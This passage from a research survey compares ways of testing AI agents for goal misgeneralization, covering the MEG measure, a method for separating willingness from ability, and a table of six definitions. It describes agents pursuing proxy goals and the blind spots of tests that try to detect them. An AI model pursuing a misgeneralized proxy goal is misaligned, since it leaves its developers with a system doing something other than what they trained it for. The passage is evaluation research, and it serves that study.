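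MEG also has difficulties when no goal is specified. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of utility functions and report the highest score. Unlike the agents-and-devices method, which spreads its prior over the candidates, this search doesn't penalize considering many goals. They acknowledge that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the class includes utility functions over the system's own actions, and they recommend measuring goals over other variables, such as states. That precaution isn't enough in the corridor. The ditherer, which moves between cells 11 and 12, is the only walker that is optimal for the goal "stay in cells 11 and 12", so it scores 6.93, the same as the right-walker.

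Even with a named goal, the score depends on how narrowly the tester describes it. The right-walker always finishes to the right of its starting cell, but its MEG towards that goal is only about 0.98, because 386 of the 1,024 possible walks achieve it. Its score for the narrower goal "reach cell 21", which it also always achieves, is seven times as high. MacDermott and colleagues found the same pattern in a 4-by-10 gridworld with a cliff and random gusts of wind, where the optimal policy's score for reaching the target region fell as they enlarged the region. A search over other goals gave higher scores, because the policy always went to the nearest target squares and so looked strongly directed towards those.

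Rajcic and Søgaard regard this as a general problem with measuring goals, since a mouse that wants cheese may want any cheese, this piece of cheese or relief from hunger. They conclude that such measures describe how well a model fits a system and don't reveal an objective property of the system. Testing is still possible on this view, because two testers who agree beforehand on the candidate goals and the method will get the same numbers, which may be evidence against one of the candidates. Their agreement would not show that the agent has exactly one goal.

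Other features of MEG matter specifically for goal misgeneralization:

- A policy that avoids something as effectively as possible can score as highly as one that seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving a negative sign to policies that do worse than random, and a test that compares the coin with a proxy would need this correction.
- MEG describes behaviour in one environment, and nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them to different places. A tester would have to measure it separately in training and at test. MacDermott and colleagues leave the use of distribution shifts to separate true goals from spurious ones to future work.
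- An agent that seeks something only as a means can look as if it wants it for its own sake. If the walker's moves affect its reward only through the cell it reaches, its MEG towards cells is at least as high as its MEG towards reward. A high score for a proxy in training therefore says little about which of the two the agent is pursuing.
- A low score isn't proof that a goal is absent. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that collects black holes and gets pulled into one whichever way it turns. Its choices make no difference, so they provide no evidence of what it wants.

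Computing MEG also requires being able to run other policies in the environment, and MacDermott and colleagues expect the calculation to become intractable in large problems. When the candidate goals come from a neural network, the search may miss the best one, so the result is only a lower bound on MEG.

A 2025 method for language models by Tom Everitt, one of MEG's inventors, and other researchers separates willingness from ability more directly, as Rajcic and Søgaard describe it. It measures a model's abilities in controlled tasks, calculates what an agent making full use of them would do, and compares this with what the model does. For the CoinRun agent at the wide gap, that would mean measuring how far it can jump before judging how willing it is to pursue the coin. The method measures willingness to pursue a goal the tester specifies, so a tester looking for a misgeneralized goal would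 still have to name the proxy.

### What each definition requires of a tester

Definitions based on internal objectives face fewer of these limits, because the tester can look at more than behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that understanding a network's algorithm might reveal goals that hold up under distribution shift. Rajcic and Søgaard tried a simple version of reading goals from networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained a second classifier to identify the task from a network's raw parameters. It did no better than chance, which they take as evidence that networks don't encode goals directly. This is weak evidence against structural definitions in general, since classifiers don't plan, and researchers who have found goal-related information in agents looked at activations, not raw parameters. The experiment does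 show that access to every parameter isn't enough without a good idea of what to look for.

The table compares the six definitions with MEG. The fourth column gives the largest setting in the main experiments for each. The last column shows whether a tester could conclude that a system failed at test without misgeneralizing its goal. Under a definition that never allows this conclusion, every failure would count as goal misgeneralization.

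| Definition | Data it needs | Choices left to the tester | Largest setting | Can it return "no"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective robustness | Behaviour in every situation | Which behaviour counts as a mistake, and how well is "well" | CoinRun, judged informally | Not as written, because some objective always fits |
| Agents and devices | Trajectories and reward at test | The goals, the devices, their weights, the model of mistakes, and how low is "low" | A 20-by-20 gridworld with hand-written trajectories | Yes, as it did for mostly random movement |
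| Retained abilities | Performance at test, before and after tuning | How much tuning is quick, and which tasks are non-trivial | Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, but no measurement of tuning | Yes, though better tuning could overturn it |
| Rival utility | Scores in training and at test, and the best possible scores | The rival, and how large a loss is serious | 13-by-13 mazes with a named proxy, and CoinRun on a loose reading | Only if the tester restricts the rival |
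| Preferences | Many choices between pairs of options | The menu, the time limit, and how consistent the choices must be | 8-by-8 mazes with 24 objects and almost 300 agents | Yes, but only about options on the menu |
| Internal objective | Activations and parameters, and the effects of editing them | What counts as search, and which part of the network is the objective | A Sokoban network with 1.29 million parameters, and GPT-OSS-20B for a goal given in its prompt | In principle, but failing to find a wrong objective is weak evidence |
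| MEG | Behaviour at test, and the ability to run other policies there | The candidate goals, how narrowly to describe them, and a threshold | A 4-by-10 gridworld | Yes for a named goal, but rarely for a broad class of goals |
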